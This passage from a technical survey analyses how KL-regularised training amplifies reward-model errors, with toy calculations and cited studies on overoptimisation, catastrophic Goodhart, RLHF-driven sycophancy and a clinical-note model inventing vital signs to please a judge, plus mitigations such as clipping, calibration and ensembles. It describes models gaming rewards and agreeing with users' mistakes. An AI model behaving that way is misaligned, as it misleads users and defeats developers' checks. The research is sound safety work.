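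Monteiro Paes and colleagues found the same effect with small samples. Curves from 10 or 100 responses underestimated the reward and stopped too early, while those from 1,000 and 10,000 nearly overlapped. They conclude that about a thousand responses are enough. But the curves could also overlap because both samples missed the same responses. Suppose the toy case had a fifth response with a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 15. At β = 1 it would receive 48% of the target's probability and raise the average reward from 2.68 to 8.6. Yet 99% of samples of 10,000 would not contain it, so the curve would appear to have converged.

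The estimated KL also has the same log n ceiling as resampling, which is 9.21 for 10,000 samples, and reaches it when one response has all the weight. The safety curve ends at 9.14, where the estimate depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Best-of-10,000 also returns the highest-scoring of 10,000 responses, so the two would nearly agree there whatever the true limit was, and their agreement at lower KLs is better evidence.

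How well best-of-N does may depend on the reward. It uses only the ranking of responses, so it favours D over C no more for a three-point lead than for a smaller one. In the toy case, best-of-10 has an average reward of 1.93 at a KL of 1.25 from the reference model, where the highest possible average is 2.51. Best-of-100 comes closer to the limit at its own KL, with 3.90 out of a possible 4.14. Measured against the target with the same KL from the reference model (β of about 0.71), best-of-100 has a reverse KL of 0.34 but a forward KL of 2.7, because it has almost stopped producing A and B. Best-of-N probably did so well in the experiments because the best responses had similar rewards.

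Missing responses mostly make the estimated limit too low. The true optimum would then be even further from PPO and GRPO than it appears, so the finding that they fall short of it is more secure than the claim that best-of-N is nearly optimal.

### Choosing a method

In both studies, sampling from the reference model and selecting good responses worked better than more elaborate training, so a developer can start by drawing a few thousand reference responses to typical prompts and scoring them. If good ones appear, best-of-N and fine-tuning on selected or weighted samples are the baselines a new method has to beat. If none appear, neither study offers a solution. System prompts can produce the behaviour without training, but the responses differ greatly from samples from the target distribution.

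The choice between the two baselines depends on how often the model will answer, because best-of-N needs N generations for every answer, while fine-tuning needs its extra compute only once. PosteriorBench isn't enough to choose between them for ordinary training, because it builds a separate sampler for each prompt and so doesn't test how much training on one prompt helps with another. A million calls per prompt is practical for studying one dangerous behaviour, but not for training an assistant on thousands of prompts.

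The rankings can't be merged either. PosteriorBench omits PPO, GRPO and best-of-N, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues omit SFT, DPG, flow networks and twist learning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also don't count the compute used for sampling, which would completely change best-of-N's rank on PosteriorBench. With a yes/no reward and ties broken at random, best-of-N's hits follow the target distribution exactly, so both KLs between hits would be zero. But if a behaviour has a probability of 1 in 100,000, best-of-N needs about 10,500 draws per answer to reach a 10% hit rate, and PosteriorBench allows two calls.

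## How training amplifies errors in the reward model

A close fit to the target is only useful if the reward that defines the target is right. Most scores are proxies, and a learned reward model, a classifier or a language-model judge will overrate some responses and underrate others. Write v(x, y) for the true reward, r(x, y) for the proxy reward that training uses, and e = r − v for the reward error. The target exponentiates the sum v + e, so the error becomes a factor of its own:

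π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(v/β) · exp(e/β) / Z(x)

This would be the target the developer wants if the factor exp(e/β) were removed and Z recomputed. The error is in effect a second reward, which training optimises as strongly as the true one. If the reward model overrates a response by 5 points at β = 1, the response's unnormalised weight is exp(5), or about 148, times too large.

An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels when the weights are normalised by Z, so only differences between errors distort the distribution. A smaller β amplifies these differences more. On the standardised reward scale that Ziegler and colleagues used, overrating a summary by half a standard deviation multiplies its weight by about 148 at β = 0.1 and by about 17 million at β = 0.03.

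These factors describe the exact target, which a trained model may not reach because networks are finite and optimisation is imperfect (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026). Their method, *PoEM*, uses models already trained on other rewards to predict the result of reinforcement learning. Their GRPO recipe also discards the scale of the reward, so the trained models moved about equally far from the reference model whatever the reward. For such a model, exp(e/β) indicates which responses gain too much probability, but not by how much.

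### One overrated response

Suppose that D, the rare response with a reward of 5 in the toy case, is in fact worthless. Its true reward is 0, and the scores of A, B and C are correct. At β = 1, D should have 0.5% of the target's probability. It gets 42%, about 87 times its proper share. (The factor is 87 and not 148 because D's extra weight also raises Z, which takes 41% of their probability from A, B and C.)

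| β | D's share | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Mean true reward if D scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.010 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.416 | 2.68 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.966 | 4.88 | 0.05 | 1.56 |

Proxy reward rises all the way down the table, but true reward peaks at 0.70, near β = 1.45, and then falls almost to zero. This fall is overoptimisation, and the peak can't be located from the proxy reward alone.

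A model that fits the target less closely can therefore have a higher true reward. The earlier model that never produces D, an extreme case of mode-dropping, has an infinite forward KL to the target at β = 1, but its mean true reward is 1.03, compared with 0.60 for a model that matches the target exactly.

Underrating a good response can lose much of the gain from training. If D deserved its 5 points but the reward model gave it 0, the target at β = 1 would have a mean true reward of 1.05. That is well below the 2.68 it would have had with the correct reward, but still above the reference model's 0.53. Overrating can leave the model worse than before training, because the overrated response can take nearly all the probability.

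### The covariance identity

The effect of training on any property of the responses, including the true reward, depends on how that property varies with the exponential weight. For any bounded quantity g(y),

E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

where Cov_ref is the covariance over responses from the reference model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this, as do Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a study of why models come to agree with users' mistakes. The proof is short. An average over the target is a weighted average over the reference model, E_ref[g · exp(r/β)]/Z. Subtracting E_ref[g] and putting both terms over Z gives the numerator

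E_ref[g · exp(r/β)] − E_ref[g] · E_ref[exp(r/β)]

which is the definition of a covariance. In the toy case at β = 1, with g as the true reward, the covariance is 0.435. Dividing by 3.565 gives 0.122, the rise from 0.48 to 0.60 in the table.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the rate of change as optimisation gets stronger:

d E_π*[g] / d(1/β) = Cov_π*( g, r )

The covariance is now over the target at the current β, which explains why true reward peaks. True reward rises while its covariance with proxy reward is positive and falls once the covariance turns negative. In the toy case, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.78 on samples from the reference model, so the reward model looks good. Under the target at β = 1, the correlation is −0.40, because D has grown from 1% of the responses to 42% while the reward model has stayed the same.

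### Why a small average error guarantees little

Developers usually check a reward model on responses much like those the reference model writes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a bound that starts from an error of this kind. If both rewards are bounded, the true reward lost by training on the proxy instead of on v is at most

(W/β) · SD_ref(v) · √( E_ref[e²] )

where SD_ref(v) is the standard deviation of the true reward over reference responses. W is the largest factor by which any response's probability rises while the reward moves in a straight line from v to r. If all rewards lie between −B and B, W can be as large as exp(2B/β). It also can't exceed one over the reference probability of the least likely response, which for long text is an even larger number.

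The loss depends on β more strongly than Monteiro Paes and colleagues' summary suggests. They say that 1/β and the mean squared error govern the loss, but W also depends on β and can grow exponentially as β falls. In the toy case, the root-mean-square error is 0.5 and the true reward's standard deviation is 0.66. At β = 5, W is 2.4 and the bound is 0.16, while the actual loss is 0.009. At β = 1, W is 41.6 and the bound is 13.6, although true rewards only range from 0 to 2. The bound is therefore useful only when optimisation is weak. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the bound but do not test it against a known true reward.

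The average also doesn't show how the error is distributed across responses. Suppose that, instead of overrating D by 5, the reward model is wrong by half a point on every response, in whichever direction lowers true reward the most. The root-mean-square error is again 0.5. At β = 0.5, these errors lower true reward by 0.54 points, compared with 1.50 for the single error on D. As β approaches zero, the half-point errors leave B and C tied for the highest score, and the target splits between them in their reference proportions, which lowers true reward by 0.77 points. The error on D lowers it by the full 2 points.

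Rarer errors can be worse and still be very hard to detect. If a worthless one-in-a-million response with a proxy reward of 14.5 were added to A, B and C, it would take about half of the target's probability at β = 1. But its contribution to the root-mean-square error on reference samples would be only 0.0145, and a test set of 10,000 responses would almost certainly not contain it.

If the reward model's error is at most ζ in either direction on every response, no response's target probability can be wrong by more than a factor of exp(2ζ/β). Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume a limit of this type in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. Their learner collects rewards as it goes and fits them with a class of functions too simple to be exactly right. The limit applies to the error of the best function in the class, for every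 prompt and response, and their main guarantees also require the learner to know it in advance. Sampling can't establish such a limit for a reward model that scores free text, because the largest error may be on a response that nobody has sampled.

#### Errors that comparison data cannot reveal

Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe one way large errors can arise even with perfect training. Suppose annotators compare refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers. Adding M to the reward of every refusal and subtracting M from the reward of every helpful answer leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, because the shift cancels within each pair. The data therefore don't determine M, but in the target distribution the shift multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(2M/β), which is 485 million for M = 1 and β = 0.1. A similar problem can arise when annotators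 judge step-by-step solutions separately from direct answers, or when a language model labels the easy pairs and people label only the hard ones.

They conclude that pairwise comparisons record only which response is better and that reward training should also use how much better it is. This is slightly overstated, because in the Bradley–Terry model the probability of winning depends on the size of the reward difference. Shapira and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and preferences that follow the model, the fitted differences equal the log-odds of the annotators' choices. The data don't determine the size of reward differences between groups that nobody compares, but a modest number of comparisons across the groups would fix this.

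### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

Very large errors matter so much that the outcome of training can depend on how quickly errors become rarer as their size increases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes heavy-tailed from light-tailed errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0, as a power law such as 1/x² does. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

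If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every β, so neither Z nor the reward-weighted target exists. The penalised objective J also has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any reward level M and any ε > 0, there is a model with average proxy reward above M and a KL from the reference model below ε.

The construction gives extreme responses a tiny extra probability. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x², so that errors above a million occur once in 10¹² responses. A model that raises their frequency to 1 in 100,000 adds more than 10 points to its average proxy reward. Its KL from the reference model is only about 0.00015 nats, and its true reward hardly changes because 99.999% of its responses are the same as before. With an exponential tail, where the probability is exp(−x), errors above a million are so much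 rarer that raising them to the same frequency requires a KL of about 10 nats. For light-tailed rewards in general, a small KL allows only a small change in average reward.

Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. Their result shows that a model with a low KL from the reference model can still be poor. Whether training will find such a model depends, they say, on the training dynamics. KL and reward could also grow together, and true reward might grow too. They think the bad outcome is more likely when the trainer caps the KL or adjusts β to hold it at a set value, as Ziegler and colleagues sometimes did.

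#### What independence does

Their positive result is that if v and e are independent and both light-tailed, and v has no upper limit, the optimal model's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The factorisation at the start of this section explains why. When the error is independent of quality, exp(e/β) inflates good and bad responses in the same proportion, so the target has the same distribution of true reward as it would without the error. For example, if the reward model overrated a random 1% of all responses by 5 points, the relative shares of A, B and C would not change. The error still does some harm, because part of the model's KL goes toward increasing e instead of v.

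The toy case breaks the independence assumption because its error falls only on a worthless response. All its rewards are bounded, so no tail is heavy, yet true reward still drops from 0.70 to almost nothing. Light tails rule out the infinite case but do not prevent ordinary overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. A reward model may overrate a long or flattering answer because of the same features that make it worse.

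They find the same division when the trainer keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the accepted responses falls back to the reference model's as the threshold rises, because an extreme proxy reward most likely comes from one extreme error. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, the average rises without limit. Both results require independence, but the existence of low-KL models with huge proxy reward does not.

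#### Tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used the models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by a Llama 2 chat model. The scores were close to normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because random tokens represent a language model's output poorly, and their scores showed no sign of a heavy tail.

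Since 16,000 samples give little information about much rarer texts, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24 but had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. Producing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, which requires huge rewards at a small KL divergence. The evidence is limited to one search on one model. It also concerns the reward, while the theorems concern the error. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but do not prove them, and the tests give no information about independence.

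### Overoptimisation in experiments

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton published scaling laws for the overoptimisation of reward models. They found that reward first grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. Performance on the true objective began to fall once this divergence became too large.

The covariance identity accounts for both stages. When optimisation is weak, the proxy reward's gain is about Var(r)/β and the KL is about Var(r)/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

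gain in proxy reward ≈ SD(r) · √(2 · KL)

gain in true reward ≈ ρ · SD(v) · √(2 · KL)

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards on reference samples. In the toy case at β = 5, the second formula predicts a gain of 0.09, and the actual gain is 0.08. The formula fails once the correlation among the model's own responses has changed, and the fall begins when it becomes negative. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their exact expression for the gain as disproving the square-root rule. But for a normally distributed reward the two agree at every β, and the scores that Kwa and colleagues sampled were close to normal, so it is not surprising that experiments found the rule.

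Reward hacking remained a problem in later work, and Coste and colleagues in 2023 and Eisenstein and colleagues in 2024 tested ensembles of reward models as a remedy. The decline in true reward is thus established, but when it starts depends on the reward model and can't be determined from the proxy reward.

A reward error can also be small and harmless in any single answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to "many small incentives". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that the company traced this habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI also writes that the habit appeared gradually, without the failed evaluation or jump in a training metric that normally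 indicates a fault.

One would expect this if the reward itself slightly favoured such metaphors. Suppose a grader gives answers containing them a bonus of 0.1, and these answers are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. At β = 0.03 the bonus multiplies their odds by 28, so a metaphor that appeared in 1 of 1,000 answers would appear in about 1 of 37, while the proxy reward would rise only slightly. These numbers are invented, and the episode is only an illustration of the mechanism.

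### Sycophancy as a measured case

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, offers a better test, because researchers can measure both the reward's bias and the resulting behaviour. Shapira and colleagues apply the covariance identity to prompts in which the user states something false. Let p be the share of reference responses that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those that agree and m₀ the average over those that correct the mistake. The change in the share of agreement is then

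p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. With weak optimisation, this happens when agreeing responses have the higher average reward. With stronger optimisation, a few extreme scores can reverse the direction. In one version of the counterexample, every agreeing response scores 1, and corrections score 0 except for 1% that score 5. If half of the reference responses agree, the target agrees 60% of the time at β = 2, 52% at β = 1 and 3% at β = 0.5. The rare high scores go to corrections here, but they could equally go to agreeing responses.

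Shapira and colleagues add that a model confident in its own knowledge is barely affected, because p · (1 − p) is then close to zero. This holds only when the rewards are moderate compared with β. For example, D starts at 1%, so its p · (1 − p) is 0.0099, but D still reaches 42%.

#### How annotators' choices become a bias

The bias can enter through the comparisons that train the reward model. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that annotators choose agreement over correction. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds is −0.09, so weak optimisation would reduce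 agreement. At β = 1, however, m₁ is 1.35 times m₀ and agreement increases, because the exponential gives the bad responses almost no weight.

The reason annotators would favour agreement is less certain. They may prefer supportive answers, and Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness. Annotators may also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they do not test this.

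#### Measuring the tilt

They took factual questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and other sets and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong suggestion ("I think the answer is…") or a challenge to a correct answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

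Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and corrective responses had the higher average on the rest. These shares were similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no less likely to favour agreement. Some of the difference in reward may reflect style, since the instruction to support the user could also produce a warmer or more confident tone, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length.

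They then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N to the ordinary responses of a different model. The share of sycophantic answers rose with N where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. Part of this result is guaranteed, because selection by a reward must favour whatever that reward ranks highest. If there are no ties, best-of-N changes any property g by exactly N · Cov_ref(g, q^(N−1)), where q is a response's quantile by reward. The result is still informative because a gap measured on scripted responses from one model predicted how selection would affect another model's ordinary responses.

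The evidence about training is more limited. The second model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before, as the theory predicts. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, and it used the full set of prompts without separating those where the reward favoured agreement.

#### The proposed correction

Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change to the target that keeps agreement with false beliefs from rising. Among all distributions that agree no more often than the reference model, they choose the one with the smallest KL to the target. The solution is a reward-weighted target again, with the reward reduced by a fixed penalty on every agreeing response:

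λ = max{ 0, β · log(m₁/m₀) }

Their β is the reciprocal of the β used here, so their formula divides by their β. The penalty brings the share of agreement back to p and keeps the target's proportions within each group.

In the toy case at β = 1, with D as the unwanted group, the formula gives a penalty of 4.26. The penalty lowers D's reward to 0.74 and returns its share to 1%. Mean true reward rises from 0.60 to 1.02, almost what a perfect reward would achieve.

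This calculation assumes a detector that recognises D every time. For agreement, a practical detector would be a language-model judge or a classifier on the model's internal activations, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training could exploit its mistakes too. A response that escapes a penalty of 4.26 keeps a 71-fold advantage over one that doesn't. Computing a penalty for every prompt is also impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with one penalty for all prompts, which limits agreement only on average. They prove that the correction is minimal but do not train a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman reported in 2024 that subtracting a similar agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, which supports the general approach but not the size of the penalty.

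### Which training methods find overrated responses

All the methods in the earlier sections have the same target when they use the same reward, so with enough samples they would all reproduce that reward's errors. They differ in how soon they find a rare, overrated response and what they do with it. The comparisons below follow from the toy case and from how the algorithms work, and are not measurements on language models.

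Forward-KL methods achieve lower true reward as their sampling improves. With 64 weighted draws from the reference model at β = 1, D is absent from about half the sets, and the average fitted distribution has a true reward of 0.74. With 1,000 draws, its true reward falls to 0.61, close to the exact target's 0.60. Small samples approximate the target poorly, but here their bias reduces the effect of the reward model's error.

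Annealing and sequential Monte Carlo are designed to find rare responses with high rewards, whether those responses are excellent or merely overrated by the reward model. An annealed run can pass through distributions with higher true reward than its final one. In the toy case, true reward is 0.67 at s = 0.5, reaches 0.70 at about s = 0.69 and falls to 0.60 at s = 1. Stopping early would help, but knowing when to stop requires measuring true reward. Replay buffers that favour high-reward responses add to the problem because the model trains on the same overrated response many times.

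The outcome of on-policy training depends more on chance. At the start, a group of four responses contains D only 4% of the time. If training never samples D, the model can settle near the distribution without it, which has a true reward of 1.03. If D appears, it has by far the largest advantage in its group, and each update makes it more likely to appear again. With the K3 loss of GRPO's standard implementation, D's share at β = 1 settles at 78% instead of 42%, and true reward falls to 0.13. Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the effect of a single extreme score, but it also inflates very small errors. In a group of four where the other three scores are equal, an outlier gets an advantage of 1.73 whether its score is 5 or 50.

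Whether training finds an error in the reward model depends less on luck when the error affects many prompts. If 1% of the responses to every prompt use a trick that the reward model overrates, a batch of 1,000 prompts with four responses each will contain about 40 examples. The same network responds to every prompt, so what it learns from those 40 examples probably carries over to the other prompts. On-policy methods are therefore likely to miss isolated mistakes in the reward model but quickly find systematic ones, such as a preference for agreement.

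Squared-error losses can train on good responses from another model that the trained model never writes, but they can also bring in errors in how the reward model scores those responses. If the other model supplies response D and the reward model scores it too high, the update raises the probability of D and lowers the probabilities of A and B, just as it would if D deserved its score. Text from another source may also be unlike anything the reward model saw in training, and its scores are least reliable on such text.

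Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, so the size of D's error doesn't affect it. In the toy case, best-of-10 has a mean true reward of 1.45. The reward-weighted target with the same KL from the reference model has a higher proxy reward but a mean true reward of 0.63. This protection disappears as N grows, because best-of-N returns D whenever D is sampled. Best-of-100 has a mean true reward of 0.73, and best-of-1,000 almost always returns D.

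This also limits how well the frontier of reward against KL measures quality. In the toy case, the distribution on the frontier has the lower true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked best-of-N, PPO and GRPO by the same reward that guided them, so their ranking shows which method gains the most proxy reward for a given KL. Comparing true reward would need a separate measure of quality, such as human judgments not used in training.

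## Ways to limit the damage from reward errors

Every remedy for reward errors changes either the target distribution or the reward that defines it. In most of the toy examples below, D is worthless but scores 5. At β = 1, D then makes up 42% of the target distribution, and the mean true reward is 0.60.

### A larger β or an earlier stop

Raising β shrinks the factor exp(e/β) for every error at once, but it also shrinks exp(v/β), so the developer gives up true reward along with the error. In the toy case, no β raises the mean true reward above 0.70, although a model that always answered C would get 2.

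*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of β with a deliberately biased judge. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model chose between two answers to trivia questions after a user had suggested the wrong one, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Having only two possible answers made it possible to calculate the target distribution exactly. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Under the target distribution, the error rate was 6.4% at β = 1, 12.6% at β = 0.5, 37.7% at β = 0.25 and 89.5% at β = 0.125. (These β values are converted, because the paper's β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it.) The judge's score contained nothing worth optimising, so a larger β could only limit the damage.

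Early stopping has a similar effect, because it leaves the model somewhere between the reference model and the target.

In a second experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits. An 8-billion-parameter judge scored the notes for completeness, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, standing in for physicians, rated their quality and counted invented facts. Before training, another model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight ordinary notes with their quality ratings. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs such as blood pressure, even if nobody had mentioned any during the visit. The table shows the results over the course of training.

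| Training updates | Judge's completeness score | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.830 | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.839 | 0.663 | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.860 | 0.589 | 15.1% |
| 128 | 0.875 | 0.563 | 19.8% |

Stopping after 32 updates would have avoided the harm, though the gain in quality by then was well within the margin of error. The judge's score rises throughout training, so it can't be used to detect the harm.

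### Choosing the strength with true labels

A small set of true labels can help to find the peak. The developer draws n responses from the reference model, gets a true reward v_i for each, and estimates the target's mean true reward at any β as

Σ w̄_i · v_i, with w̄_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

This uses the estimator by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, which allows the reward that measures performance to differ from the one that guides training. The same labels work for every β, and no training is needed.

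The method fails when the labelled set contains no overrated response. In the toy case, 37% of sets of 100 responses lack D. The estimated true reward then rises toward 2 as β falls, so the developer picks the smallest β available, where the true reward is close to zero.

Labels on the trained model's own responses are more reliable, because training makes D common. A sample of twenty responses from the target misses D 18% of the time at β = 2 and almost never at β = 1. Locating the peak precisely would still take many labels, about 900 at each setting to separate the true reward of 0.67 at β = 2 from the 0.60 at β = 1 by two standard errors. But the curve is fairly flat there, so missing the peak slightly loses little true reward, and a few dozen labels would be enough to detect the collapse to 0.05 at β = 0.5.

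The best optimisation strength is easier to find if the curve of true reward against strength has only one peak. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger, and they apply it to best-of-N and to exponentially weighted distributions. They call the strength at the peak the hacking threshold. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this threshold using paired proxy and true scores.

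The theorem allows any bounded, non-negative true reward, which seems too general. Suppose the toy case had a fifth response with a reference probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 8 and a true reward of 2. Mean true reward would peak at 0.70 near β = 1.45, fall to 0.13 at β = 0.5 and then rise to 1.99 at β = 0.2. With exponential weighting, mean true reward is guaranteed to have a single peak if true reward rises and then falls as proxy reward increases. Without that condition, a developer who stops at the first decline may miss a later rise, but stopping is safer than continuing in the hope of one.

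### Clipped and rank-based rewards

Clipping replaces the reward r with min(r, c), which caps every score at c. With c = 2 and β = 1, D's share of the target drops from 42% to 3.4%, and mean true reward rises to 1.00, close to the 1.03 that a correct score for D would give. Clipping still helps at smaller β, because D's clipped score can equal C's but not exceed it. As β approaches zero, C's share approaches 90% and D's approaches 10%, for a mean true reward of 1.8.

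Clipping does harm when the high score is right. If D's score of 5 were correct, the same clip at β = 1 would cut mean true reward from 2.68 to 1.17. The result also depends on the clipping level c. With c = 3, D keeps 8.8% of the target distribution. With c = 1, the reward no longer distinguishes C from B, and mean true reward is 0.77. Choosing c therefore requires true labels, as choosing β does.

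Clipping also doesn't correct errors within the permitted range. The trivia judge's scores were already bounded between −1 and 1, but the target at β = 0.125 was still wrong on nine out of ten questions.

#### Calibrating against the reference model

A reward based on ranks limits the top scores without a hand-picked cap. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the calibrated reward of a response as the probability that it scores higher than a random reference response to the same prompt, with ties counted as half. Apart from ties, this is the quantile reward that QRPO uses.

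In the toy case, the calibrated rewards of A to D are 0.30, 0.75, 0.945 and 0.995, so D's lead over C shrinks from 3 points to 0.05. At β = 0.1, D has 11% of the probability under the target distribution, and mean true reward is 1.48. Mean true reward peaks at 1.54 near β = 0.065, more than twice the best result with the raw scores. But D still ranks first, and at β = 0.01 it has 94% of the probability and mean true reward drops to 0.11. Calibration makes overoptimisation slower and easier to avoid, but the developer still has to choose β.

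Balashankar and colleagues checked how far raw scores are from ranks by scoring 100 responses to each of 10 prompts. The average gap was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fixed transformations such as squaring the score left it above 0.15, while a correction based on each prompt's own quantiles reduced it to 0.02. To save computation, they also use a version that needs only the median score for each prompt:

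log(calibrated reward) = log r · log 0.5 / log r_median

This formula fixes the median response at 0.5 but preserves much of the raw scores' spread. If the median is 0.6, a response that scores 0.7 gets 0.62 and one that scores 0.99 gets 0.99. The first might outrank 95% of reference responses, in which case true ranks would put the two at most 0.05 apart. The formula can therefore leave an overrated response with a much bigger lead than true ranks would.

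They report that calibration reduces reward hacking, and that their full method raises win rates by 3–8% when users see the best or worst of several samples. A larger model from the same family as the policy supplied the true rewards, so the tests may miss errors that the two reward models share. The full method also transforms the calibrated reward u, for instance into exp(10u) when the finished model will use best-of-N sampling. This stretches the differences among top-ranked responses again, which probably removes some of calibration's protection against reward hacking.

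### Choosing among samples without training

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, and in the toy case its mean true reward peaks at 1.52 when N is 17.

Soft best-of-N draws n candidates and returns one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the candidate's reward. Some methods use the same resampling step to prepare training data, but soft best-of-N runs it each time the model answers. The choice approaches ordinary best-of-N as β nears zero and becomes almost uniformly random when β is very large. Khalaf and colleagues recommend the method as a hedge against reward errors, since raising β can make it less likely to return the highest-scoring candidate.

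Whether this works depends on the scale of the scores. With 1,000 candidates and β = 1, soft selection has a mean true reward of 0.61, compared with almost none for ordinary best-of-N. With 64 candidates, softening lowers true reward from 1.05 to 0.74. Soft selection usually picks D when it is present, because of its 3-point lead, and often passes over C for something worse when D is absent. Khalaf and colleagues assume that proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which in practice means replacing scores with ranks first. D's lead is then small enough for a moderate β to limit how often D is picked.

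They also propose best-of-Poisson, which sets N to one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Its only setting is μ, while soft best-of-N has two settings. When rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum possible for the same average reward. Best-of-Poisson therefore closely approximates the rank-based target, but not the target for the raw scores.

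### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. If the trainer averages n scores, the target becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( (1/n) Σ_k r_k(x, y)/β )

Averaging the scores from an ensemble of n reward models gives a target distribution that is the geometric mean of the n separate targets, normalised to sum to one. Taking the minimum score is more cautious, because one low score is enough to keep a response's weight low, even if the other scores are high.

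Suppose two more models in the toy case score D at 0 and agree with the first on everything else. At β = 1, averaging the three scores gives D a reward of 1.67 and 2.5% of the target, and the target's mean true reward is 1.01. Using the minimum score instead gives D 0.5% of the target and raises the mean true reward to 1.03. The two rules differ more when one score is extreme. If the first model gave D 10 points, averaging would give D 12% of the target at β = 1 and 50% at β = 0.5, while the minimum would not change.

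The minimum does badly when one model underrates a good response. If D deserved 5 points and one of three models gave it 0, the mean true reward would be 1.50 with the average and 1.05 with the minimum, compared with 2.68 with the correct score. The minimum also lowers scores most where the models disagree most, so it discourages unusual responses, including good ones.

#### What averaging guarantees

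Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the true reward obtained by training on an average of n models approaches the ideal value as n grows, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. They assume that:

- the models are independent draws from one process, such as repeated training runs
- all rewards are bounded
- the process is right on average for every prompt and response

The rate follows from their earlier bound on the loss from a proxy, because averaging n independent errors reduces their root-mean-square size by √n. The constant multiplying the rate still depends on β and can be very large. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the log-weight at β = 0.1 is 5 nats, and reducing it to 1 nat takes 25 models. At β = 0.03, reaching 1 nat takes about 280 models.

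The third assumption is the hardest to believe, because reward models trained on the same comparisons learn the same annotator habits. If every member shares an error b, the average converges to v + b. Adding members removes only the errors they do not share. If all three models in the toy case gave D 5 points, D would keep its 42% under either rule. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic bias to future work.

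Experiments are consistent with this. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembling methods in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) and found that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. In the sycophancy study by Shapira and colleagues, three reward models of very different sizes favoured agreement on similar shares of prompts, which suggests a common cause.

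### Combining several models and rewards

A trainer can also pool language models, raising each one's probabilities to a power (tempering) before applying the exponential weights:

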